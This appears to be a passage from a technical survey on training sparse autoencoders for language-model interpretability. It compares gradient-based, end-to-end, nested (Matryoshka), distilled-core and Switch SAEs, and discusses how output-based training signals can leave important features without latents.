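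In an even clearer case, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) inserted frozen Gemma Scope SAEs into Gemma 2 models and trained adapters on the later layers to bring the predictions back towards those of the original models. After 15 million tokens, this had closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap for a wide range of SAEs. Every latent still fired on exactly the same tokens, so the allocation hadn't changed.

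Loss added can therefore change greatly without any change in which features have latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights came close to fully trained ones in next-token loss and KL divergence. In one comparison, however, an SAE with a frozen random decoder explained only 27% of the variance, while the trained SAE explained 81%.

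Still, a shared correction doesn't explain everything. Fine-tuning the SAE clearly beat placing adapters only after it. Fine-tuning also changed some latents individually, mostly in the decoder. The encoder changed less in three of the four configurations Karvonen examined, so most latents would probably keep much the same interpretation. A variant in *ScopeSAE* (2026) fine-tunes only the decoder with KL divergence, which leaves what the encoder detects unchanged.

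Full end-to-end training seems to make larger changes. When Braun and colleagues matched latents from the SAE trained with the later-layer term to those from an ordinary SAE, many had a close counterpart, but a separate group had none. The unmatched latents may represent features that squared error gives little weight to, or they may divide up the same features differently. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

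Results on *SAEBench* suggest that the new latents aren't clearly better. In Karvonen's comparison, end-to-end SAEs added about as much loss as fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests, including those for feature absorption and for changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others. Karvonen suggests the lack of shuffling could be responsible. Fine-tuning with 32 passages per batch instead of two made little difference to the scores, but that experiment didn't use full end-to-end training.

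Good predictions don't guarantee sensible latents, as absorption shows. The absorbing latent for "short" reconstructs the activation exactly, so the KL divergence is zero. Training on the model's output therefore doesn't penalise the SAE for failing to separate the word from its first letter.

The short fine-tune also had mixed results. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, it improved scores on detecting labelled concepts with few latents and on changing single attributes, but worsened them on removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, with better scores on removing correlations and worse ones on changing attributes. Karvonen points out that the benchmark may give higher scores to latents that are easy to interpret than to latents that match the model's computation.

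These experiments give only indirect evidence that output-based training gives latents to important features that previously had none. A more direct test would list specific features, measure how much each affects the output, and count how many gain or lose a latent when the training signal changes. Templeton and colleagues' counts of chemical elements and cities could serve as a template.

The short fine-tune is the obvious choice for someone who mainly wants a dictionary that disrupts the model less, because it takes little compute and needs no gradients afterwards. Someone looking for missing features should probably improve the training data first, since a 25-million-token fine-tune contains hardly any examples of rare features.

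### Weights without gradients

It is also possible to weight the reconstruction error without using the model's output. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, multiply the error in each dimension of the activation by its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \Gamma(x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_d), \qquad \gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha}.$$

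Here $s_i$ is the variance of dimension $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\alpha = 1$, a dimension with twice the variance of another gets four times the weight on its squared error.

Cui and colleagues distinguish between reconstructing an activation and recovering its features. Suppose one dimension stores the second feature minus the third, and their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8. The dimension's value is 0.2, so an SAE that uses the same directions for encoding recovers 0.2 for the second feature and zero for the third. They derive that dimensions mixing many features should get less weight, because this interference makes a dimension's reconstruction error a poor guide to the error on the features. They treat higher variance as a rough sign that a dimension mixes fewer features.

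On Pythia-160M, weighting with $\alpha = 1$ raised the interpretability ratings given by a language model at all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, with an average of 3.8. The description of this experiment is ambiguous because it defines $s_i$ as the variance of a latent, but the loss has one weight per dimension of the activation.

This method addresses a different problem from gradient SAEs. Squared error already emphasizes dimensions that vary a lot, and these weights increase that emphasis. A feature that is small but important to the output could therefore lose latents. Cui and colleagues tested how interpretable the latents were, not whether they affect the model's predictions.

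### Scoring latents after training

Finding the important latents in an existing dictionary may not require retraining it. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, multiply each latent's strength by the gradient of the model's score for its own answer, then average over the input tokens. Unlike a gradient SAE, their method, GradSAE, only scores latents and involves no SAE training.

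They tested it on a 131,000-latent SAE for layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using questions the model had answered correctly. About 103 latents were active per example. Of the half with the strongest activations, only 18% were also in the top half by gradient score. The next table shows the percentage of answers that stayed exactly right after the researchers switched off the top latents under each ranking.

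| Latents switched off | Ranked by activation | Ranked by gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Switching off the lowest-scoring latents hardly affected the answers under either ranking. This is good evidence that a latent can fire strongly without mattering much to a particular answer. Steering with the high-scoring latents was much less successful. The researchers replaced the top latents for one question with those for another about the same passage, to try to get the second question's answer. This worked at most 8.0% of the time with gradient scores, compared with 4.6% with activations.

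Gradient scores are also a better guide to interventions than some other common scores. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) chose latents by the size of their coefficients in a linear probe. The coefficients were typically more than 100 times as large as the measured effects of steering with those latents in small steps.

However, scoring a finished dictionary can't find a feature that has no latent. If the feature's contribution is in the reconstruction error, no score will reflect it. A score can influence allocation only if a later round of training uses it, as in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which keeps the encoder directions of latents with high attribution and retrains the rest.

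Picozzi's Fisher matrix $G$ gives a more accurate score for the total change in the model's predictions. If deleting a latent changes the activation by $\delta$, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$. Across 303 deletions from an SAE for Pythia-410M, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking by measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the ranking by activation strength.

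Activation strength did surprisingly well here, given how poorly it worked for Shu and colleagues. One likely reason is that KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, while their test concerned one particular answer. A strong latent may change many probabilities without affecting that answer. The Picozzi experiment also covered only 57 latents in one SAE, so it provides little evidence about the rare latents that are hardest to judge.

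Picozzi reports that a related method also improves SAE training. In a test with known features planted in Pythia-410M activations, the method raised the average similarity between the decoder directions and those features from 0.167 to 0.480. But it corrects for how often and how strongly latents fire together, much like BeFOND, and doesn't use the model's predictions. The result is therefore evidence that this kind of correction helps SAEs learn decoder directions faster, but using Fisher scores to decide which features get latents still needs to be tested.

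## Reserving part of the dictionary

In most of the SAEs described so far, any latent could end up representing any feature. A researcher can instead assign a role to a block of latents before training. The block might have to reconstruct activations without the rest of the dictionary, hold directions copied from an earlier SAE, or process only some of the tokens.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-studied example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it to reduce feature splitting and absorption, which get worse as dictionaries grow. The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the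 loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. All the reconstructions use the same latent strengths, so the SAE runs its encoder only once per token. With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer.

(Two groups developed the method independently and even chose the same name, according to the forum post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The "Matryoshka SAE" in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* is a different method, which nests the active budget by applying TopK several times with increasing $k$.)

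To see why a broad latent survives, let $a$, $d$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "animal", "dog" and "cat". The activation is $a + d$ on a dog token, $a + c$ on a cat token and $a$ on any other animal, and the three cases are equally common. As with "short" and "starts with S", an ordinary SAE can use one slot instead of two on each dog or cat token by learning one latent with decoder direction $a + d$, another with $a + c$, and an animal latent that fires only on other animals.

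An added prefix that contains only the animal latent leaves a squared error of 1 on dogs and cats if that latent fires on every animal. If the latent stops firing on dogs and cats, the error rises to 2, because the prefix lacks the narrower latents that would supply the missing $a$. But absorption also frees a slot on each of these tokens, which another latent with strength $s$ could use to lower the full reconstruction's error by about $s^2$. Absorption therefore lowers the total error only if $s$ is above 1.

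This protection works only if the broad latent and the narrow one are in different blocks. If both first appear in the same prefix, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, so absorption does not make any reconstruction worse.

### What nesting improves

Bussmann and colleagues found the expected difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept a latent for female words that fired on both.

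Their main experiment used an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The next table compares this SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, both with an average of 40 active latents. The absorption rate is the share of tokens on which absorption stops a first-letter latent from firing.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
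| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption lowers the error. With larger active budgets, the Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK. They did better than BatchTopK at every budget on 35 classification tasks in which a classifier could use only one latent.

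Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two tests of how well latents isolate a concept, but these gains are weak evidence of improvement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. When 500 latents were deleted, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

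The artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, which arranges many of its features in hierarchies, provides better support. When the SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the data had features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best of the five types tested, despite poor reconstruction. They did worse when few latents could be active on each input, apparently because of dead latents. But Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on models trained to play chess and Othello.

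For allocation, the main limitation of nesting is that it favours features that are already well served. The first 2,048 latents go to the features that lower the error most, which are the frequent and strong ones. The absorption test uses first-letter features, which are of this kind, so it provides little evidence about rarer ones. The last block contains 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary. A moderately rare feature and its narrower versions could easily all end up there, where nothing prevents absorption. Needing one latent per letter instead of three should free some latents, but none of these tests measures whether they went to features that previously had no latent.

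*Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the order of the latents also doesn't show which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Researchers have to infer this from which latents fire together. Bussmann and colleagues did this for a sports-team latent, which often fired with narrower latents for team rankings and headlines about teams.

### The cost of a narrow first block

The first block is in effect a very narrow SAE, and a narrow SAE can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent. In the animal example, ignoring the bias, the best direction for a prefix of one latent is proportional to $a + 0.37d + 0.37c$. Using this direction instead of $a$ lowers the prefix's average error on animals from 0.67 to 0.42. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that an additional assumption, such as centred or symmetric data, is needed to argue that the smallest prefix learns the broad feature.

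Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing "hedging". It resembles the mixing caused by a low active budget, but it comes from having too few latents. To measure it, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, part of its direction should move to the new latent, so they checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with an SAE trained on the same tokens without the extra latents.

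In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets took the largest component from an existing latent for "rel", an attribute that pages use to link style sheets and other files. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. The first prefix in the Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe.

Absorption subtracts the narrow features from a broad latent's encoder, while hedging adds them. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's error its own weight $\beta_m$, hoping the two effects would cancel. In an artificial example with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents.

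On Gemma-2-2B, they used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and made each weight a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix about a third of the weight of the largest, SAEs did better at classification and had less splitting than with equal weights or an ordinary loss, and absorption stayed low. They trained ten SAEs for each setting, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. But a single weight per prefix can't balance the two effects for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

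Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, proportional to the number of latents each prefix added, and found that they made absorption worse. With the five prefixes from their main experiment, this scheme would give the smallest prefix a seventeenth of the weight of the largest, so the weights may have been too unequal. They also tried different numbers of prefixes. Using ten instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but it damaged the model's predictions considerably more and made the latents harder to explain.

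### A core of latents chosen by attribution

A reserved block can also hold latents that have already proved useful. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of latents in ordinary SAEs follows a power law, which suggests that a fairly small subset does much of the work. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling look for such a subset and carry it over from one SAE to the next. They call the subset the core and the resulting SAEs Distilled Matryoshka SAEs. The procedure is a cycle:

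1. Take a trained Matryoshka SAE and score the latents in its smallest prefix by their effect on the model's next-token loss.
2. Sort the latents by score and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE, copy the core's encoder directions into it and freeze them. Everything else starts afresh, including the core latents' offsets and decoder directions.
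4. Train the new SAE with the core included in every prefix, then return to the first step.

For example, if five latents have scores of 50, 25, 16, 6 and 3, the first three account for 91% of the total and become the core. The score uses attribution, as gradient SAEs do. For latent $j$ it is

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\big(\,|z_j\,(g \cdot \bar{d}_j)|\,\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the latent's strength, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\bar{d}_j$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over a sample of tokens.

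During these cycles, core latents can fire whenever their scores are positive, and BatchTopK applies only to the rest of the dictionary. This keeps competition for slots from affecting the core's attribution. Martin-Linares and Ling started from a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran seven cycles with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens and an active budget of 320 for the latents outside the core. Their final core is the 197 latents (0.3% of the dictionary) selected after both the sixth and seventh cycles.

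### What the core can and cannot contain

The percentile excludes rare features. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix computes the percentile over all sampled tokens, including those on which the latent doesn't fire. If a latent fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens, its attribution is zero on more than 99%, so its 99th percentile is also zero. It then can't be in the smallest set that reaches 90%, however much it matters when it fires.

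Suppose one latent fires on 0.5% of tokens with an attribution of 2 each time, and another fires on 5% with an attribution of 0.1. The first has twice the average attribution (0.01 against 0.005), but at the 99th percentile it scores 0 and the second scores 0.1, because the first fires on less than 1% of tokens. The paper gives 0.99 only as an example, so the experiments may have used a different cutoff, but any fixed percentile gives a score of 0 to latents that fire too rarely. With 320 of 65,536 latents active, the average latent fires on about 0.5% of tokens. Latents in the smallest prefix tend to fire more often, which is presumably why enough of them pass the cutoff.

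The choice of candidates adds to this bias. A latent can enter the core only from the existing core or the smallest prefix, and nesting already fills that prefix with the features that reduce the error most. Attribution therefore only chooses among frequent, broadly useful directions. Averaging over all tokens would at least credit a rare latent in proportion to its frequency and importance, as in the weighted allocation model, but it would also be more sensitive to a few extreme values.

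To check that the core was useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another SAE with random encoder directions in place of the core's. In that SAE, the average number of active core latents fell towards zero during training, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using its core. This supports the claim that the distilled directions are better than random ones, but almost any directions taken from a trained SAE would probably be better too. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that distillation guided by attribution is essential for finding a core that stays useful. A more informative control would freeze 197 latents chosen either by how often they fire or at random from the smallest prefix.

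They then used the core in new SAEs with active budgets from 20 to 640. On *SAEBench*, these SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and were better at changing one attribute of a concept without affecting others. But at the smallest budgets, their latents were much harder for a language model to explain.

Exempting the core from the budget also gives these SAEs extra active latents. To compensate, Martin-Linares and Ling reduced the budget for the other latents in proportion to the core's share of the dictionary. This lowered a budget of 320 only to 319 and left a budget of 40 unchanged, so they also plotted the results against the measured number of active latents and trained further SAEs in which the core had to compete for a place in the budget. The overall pattern was similar, so the extra active latents probably don't explain it.

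The procedure is sensitive to the active budget. In a preliminary test with four cycles per setting, few latents stayed in the core from one cycle to the next when $k$ was between 20 and 80, and many more did at 160 and 320. At $k = 640$, training broke down after the first cycle and the SAE could no longer reconstruct activations. (The later SAEs with a budget of 640 used the core found at 320.)

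These results all come from one layer of one model and a single final core. Finding the core took seven full training runs, although each later SAE that uses it takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. Freezing the encoder directions also doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning, because its offset and decoder direction can still change. The method's main potential benefit is that people could reuse their interpretations of a few common latents. It has little effect on which features the other 65,339 latents represent.

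### Dividing the dictionary among experts

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve blocks for a different purpose, to save compute. Their Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. The router computes a probability for each expert and picks the most likely one, $i^*$:

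$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$, a TopK SAE without biases. Multiplying its output by $p_{i^*}(x)$ lets the router learn from the reconstruction error.

An ordinary SAE computes a score for every latent on every token, even though only a few latents fire. A Switch SAE computes scores only for the latents in one expert. For a Switch SAE on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents and 64 experts, the paper's formula implies about 59 times less computation per activation, including the router's computation.

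On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with a tenth of the training compute. At equal width, though, they did worse than TopK SAEs. The gap grew with the number of experts and shrank as dictionaries got wider. It was small for the residual stream but larger for the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks. In one feed-forward block, the share of the model's loss recovered fell from 88.8% to 70.1%.

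Part of the gap probably comes from duplicated latents. If a feature appears on tokens that go to different experts, each expert needs its own latent for it. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Mudide and colleagues conclude that strict duplicates reduce the dictionary's capacity by up to 10%. Less exact duplicates would reduce it further, since the average similarity between neighbours was also higher in Switch SAEs.

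Frequent features are the most likely to appear in every expert's tokens, so they should have the most duplicates. Mudide and colleagues tested how well a language model could explain the latents, and they attribute a pattern in the results to duplicates of frequent features. Rare features, by contrast, may not be learned. Suppose a feature occurs 500 times in the training data and the router spreads those tokens evenly over 64 experts. Each expert then receives about eight of them, which is probably too few to learn the feature. A router that sends similar tokens to the same expert would avoid this, but nobody has checked how often the router does that for rare features in these SAEs.

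The training loss also encourages the router to use all the experts equally. With $n$ experts, it includes a term proportional to

$$n \sum_i f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. For four experts, the sum comes to 1 if the tokens are spread evenly and 4 if one expert gets them all with certainty. Since the experts also have equal widths, a kind of text that makes up half the tokens will get roughly half the dictionary. The division among experts therefore follows how common each kind of text is, much like the division that ordinary training produces.

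A Switch SAE still makes sense when compute is the main constraint. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, it uses about as much compute per activation as one ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents. Even if 10% of its 196,608 latents were lost to duplicates, about 177,000 would remain.

### Dividing latents among layers

Someone who wants to study a whole model has to decide how many latents to give each layer, and there is very little evidence on how to do this. Researchers usually give every layer the same number. Mudide and colleagues did so when they tested several layers of GPT-2, using 24,576 latents and 64 active slots for each. For the residual stream, their TopK SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance at layer 2, 99.7% at layer 4, 98.9% at layer 8 and 97.3% at layer 10.

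These figures don't show whether later layers should get more latents, because some of the error would remain at any width. The best division depends on how much error another latent would remove at each layer, and finding it would require training SAEs of several widths per layer and comparing how quickly their errors fall as width increases.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, gave later layers more latents. They trained an eight-layer language model on 37 mostly nineteenth-century novels by ten women, then trained an SAE for each layer, each with 50 active latents. The activations have 896 dimensions. The SAEs have three times that many latents for layers 1 and 2, four times for layers 3 to 5, and five times for layers 6 to 8. They reasoned that early layers mostly represent words and grammar, while later ones represent more abstract and entangled meanings.

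This is plausible, but Mahran and Simbeck don't compare the division with any other in their evaluation of the SAEs. The natural comparison would split the same 29,568 latents evenly, with 3,696 in each layer. They did find that many more latents in later layers responded selectively to social concepts such as marriage and class, with 4 in layer 1 and 147 in layer 7. The difference in width is far too small to account for that increase. However, the increase only shows where the model represents those eleven concepts, and a count of latents for grammar might have been higher in the early layers.

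Their results also show why raw squared error is a bad way to compare layers. The mean squared error rose from 0.128 at layer 1 to 1.673 at layer 8, even though the reconstructions at layer 8 were closer in direction to the original activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.828 compared with 0.705. The activations at layer 8 must be much longer on average, so the same relative error produces a larger squared error. Dividing latents to minimise the total squared error would therefore favour the late layers just because their activations are longer. Loss added or KL divergence would put the layers on a common scale, though errors at different layers can still affect the same prediction.

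A crosscoder avoids fixing a number of latents for each layer by training one dictionary on several layers at once. Each latent has one activation per token and a separate decoder direction for each layer. If a feature persists through eight layers, eight separate SAEs would each need a latent for it, while a crosscoder could use one. That could free a lot of capacity, but a comparison at equal total width is needed to show whether the freed latents go to new features or to finer versions of common ones. Scale also remains a problem, because a crosscoder that sums squared errors without rescaling the activations will give the layers with the largest activation norms the most influence over what its latents represent.

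## Risks of letting the interpreted model supply the signal

Gradient SAEs, end-to-end SAEs and distilled cores all use the interpreted model's outputs to influence which features get latents. If this signal understates a feature's importance, the feature may get no latent, and the finished dictionary will not show that it is missing. Researchers have measured some of the ways this could happen, while others follow from the mathematics and a few are still conjecture.

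### Flat regions around activations

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to an activation, but when the autoencoder has no latent for a feature, the feature's whole contribution can be lost. The two effects can differ greatly because small changes to a trained model's activations have little effect on its output. *Interim research report* rotated activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when the starting point was an artificial vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

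The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. One explanation is that the plateau helps correct errors. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so a model needs some way to suppress small amounts of noise spread over many features.

Plateaus may matter more in larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no plateaus in randomly initialised models, and found that the boundaries between plateaus sharpened with more training and larger model size. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its feed-forward blocks. Holding these blocks' outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The feed-forward blocks' derivatives were small on plateaus and rose sharply at the boundaries.

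Backpropagation multiplies by these same derivatives, so an activation on a plateau tends to have a small gradient even if a boundary is nearby. The plateaus also got flatter with more layers between the change and the measurement, which would make gradients least reliable for SAEs on early layers. This fits Olmo and colleagues' finding that gradient estimates track true changes in loss best in later layers and for small perturbations.

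In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found similar regions, which they call basins, in recent Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and activations from compliant replies into another. Pushing an activation into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless request. A gradient computed well inside the compliance basin could therefore make the refusal direction look unimportant, even though a larger push along it changes the whole reply.

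Local estimates also have trouble telling a feature from a mixture of features. Suppose two orthogonal features have the same weight under the Fisher matrix $G$ and don't interact, so that $d_1^\top G\,d_1 = d_2^\top G\,d_2 = w$ and $d_1^\top G\,d_2 = 0$. An even mixture then has the weight

$$\frac{(d_1+d_2)^\top G\,(d_1+d_2)}{2} = w,$$

the same as either feature alone.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that real models respond differently to a single feature direction and a mixture of two when the changes are large. They made candidate feature directions from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and rotated activations towards one direction or a mixture of two. Across six models, leaving the plateau took a larger rotation for a mixture. They summarise this with an exponent, which was about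 2.3, compared with 2 for a quadratic response. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be pushed about 5% further than either direction alone, so the local estimate misses a real but small effect. The exponent was closer to 2 for SAE decoder directions.

Some evidence also suggests that gradients work well enough in practice. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested them on four model-SAE pairs by deleting single latents. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. But allocation depends on the size of the effect as well as its sign. Picozzi, however, reports a sign agreement of only 0.354 for a standard gradient estimate in the 303 deletions from Pythia-410M. That is worse than guessing, so the two papers may count agreement differently.

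*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites more direct evidence that a gradient can give the wrong size for an effect. Lindsey found that deleting a latent affected the model's performance significantly more than doubling its strength did. A gradient predicts effects of equal size, because the two changes move the activation by the same amount in opposite directions.

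Olmo and colleagues list plateaus as a limitation of gradient SAEs. They suggest also favouring directions with large higher-order derivatives, but don't know how to do this efficiently. Deleting each latent and measuring the result would avoid the gradient approximation, but with 80 active latents it could take 80 extra forward passes per token, compared with one backward pass for a whole passage.

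The plateaus are well measured, but their effect on which features get latents is still conjecture, because nobody has compared a dictionary trained with gradients to one trained with measured deletions.

### Confident predictions

Gradients also shrink when the model predicts the next token confidently, which follows directly from the loss. Let $u_v$ be the model's logit for token $v$, meaning its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If token $t$ comes next, the loss is

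$$L = -\log p_t = -u_t + \log\sum_w e^{u_w}.$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = p_v - y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The derivative is therefore the probability minus the target. For a correct token it is $-0.5$ when the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, and $-0.01$ when the probability is 0.99. The gradient at the SAE's layer is

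$$g = J^\top(p - y),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If $J$ is similar on the two tokens, and the remaining probability is spread in the same proportions, the gradient is 50 times smaller on the confident one.

The true effect of deleting a latent doesn't shrink nearly as much. Suppose a latent adds 5 to the correct token's logit and affects no other logit. The table compares the gradient estimate with the exact result.

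| Probability of the correct token | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for its logit | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Estimated rise in loss from deletion | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Actual rise in loss | 4.31 | 0.91 |
| Probability after deletion | 0.007 | 0.40 |

In the confident case, the estimate is about 18 times too small. The latent makes the model confident, which in turn makes the latent look unimportant. The features that cause a model to refuse a request could therefore get very small gradients when the model is nearly certain to refuse.

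In a gradient SAE, this means that gradients would change which latents are selected mainly on tokens where the model is unsure. If $|g \cdot d_i|$ is 0.00004 on the uncertain token, the selection rule multiplies the latent's ordinary score by 5. On the confident token, the multiplier would be 1.08, so selection would be almost the same as under TopK.

Averaging over the model's own predictions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a direction that affects only one token's logit, by one unit per unit of strength, the Fisher weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The weight falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, a factor of about 25. One could instead use the gradient of the correct token's logit, which doesn't contain the factor $p - y$. That signal would still be small on a plateau, and it would also credit latents that raise every logit equally,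 even though raising them equally doesn't change the predictions.

End-to-end training is less exposed to this problem because it runs the model on the actual reconstruction. If the reconstruction leaves out the latent in the table, the predictions change a lot and the KL divergence is large.

### Features that are present but idle

A feature can be common in the training text and still have almost no effect on the model's predictions there. Suppose a model has a feature that represents the user being a child, and this feature is present on 1% of tokens. The feature changes the model's predictions only when the conversation turns to certain subjects, which happens on one in 10,000 of those tokens.

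Squared error counts this feature every time it is present. If the weighted rule gives it a weight of 1 where it affects the output and 0 elsewhere, its average weight is 0.0001, and the product of average weight and frequency is one in a million. With $\beta = 1$, the feature gets a hundredth of the latents it would get with a weight of 1 everywhere, which could easily be none. An output-based signal can therefore leave out a feature that ordinary training would have represented.

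The SAE has plenty of examples from which to learn the feature's direction, so this problem differs from that of rare data. Adding more of the same text wouldn't help, because the proportion of influential tokens would stay the same.

Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution, so a feature that is idle there is unimportant by definition. They found that the ordinary SAE used 593 latents for one direction, while their SAE trained on predictions and later layers used almost none because the direction had little effect on the output. A feature dropped in this way might matter on other text, but this is conjecture.

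The later-layer term partly protects idle features from being left out of the SAE. If a feature persists in the residual stream, omitting it adds to the squared error at every later layer, even if the feature never affects the output. Braun and colleagues consider it a drawback that this term may encourage the SAE to learn less functionally important features, but an auditor might want the term for that reason.

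Gradient SAEs offer weaker protection. A latent with zero gradient keeps its ordinary score, but a typical latent's score is multiplied by three to four. The latent with zero gradient must therefore be three to four times as strong as a typical competitor to be selected.

### What next-token loss leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of a feature's effect on next-token loss could give an auditor the wrong priorities. The loss measures how well the model predicts text, usually written by someone else. An auditor may care more about whether the model gives dangerous advice or misleads people in its own replies.

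Averaging over tokens makes this worse. Suppose one token in a 200-token reply decides whether the advice is safe. Deleting one feature raises the loss on that token by 2 and changes nothing else, so its average effect is 0.01. Deleting a formatting feature raises the loss on every token by 0.02, so its average effect is 0.02 and it gets twice the importance score of the first feature.

Braun and colleagues found extra latents for document boundaries and line breaks after training on predictions. This is slight evidence that output-based training favours formatting, but it doesn't establish that it generally does, because other groups of latents shrank.

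Quantities other than the loss also have gradients. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* defines attribution for a broad class of output measures, which could include the model's preference for refusing over complying. Deleting a set of latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect on held-out prompts than deleting a set chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Picozzi similarly used gradients for truthfulness and sycophancy to steer models.

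These experiments used the gradients to choose latents or interventions, so we don't know how well such signals would work for allocating capacity. The signals would also require the auditor to name the behaviour in advance and supply prompts that bring it out. A dictionary trained this way might be good for studying a known problem but poor for finding an unexpected one.

### Training and testing on the same quantity

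Loss added is a standard way to judge SAEs, but methods that use the model's output train on that quantity or something close to it. This makes loss added a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, because some improvement is automatic whether or not the latents match the model's features any better.

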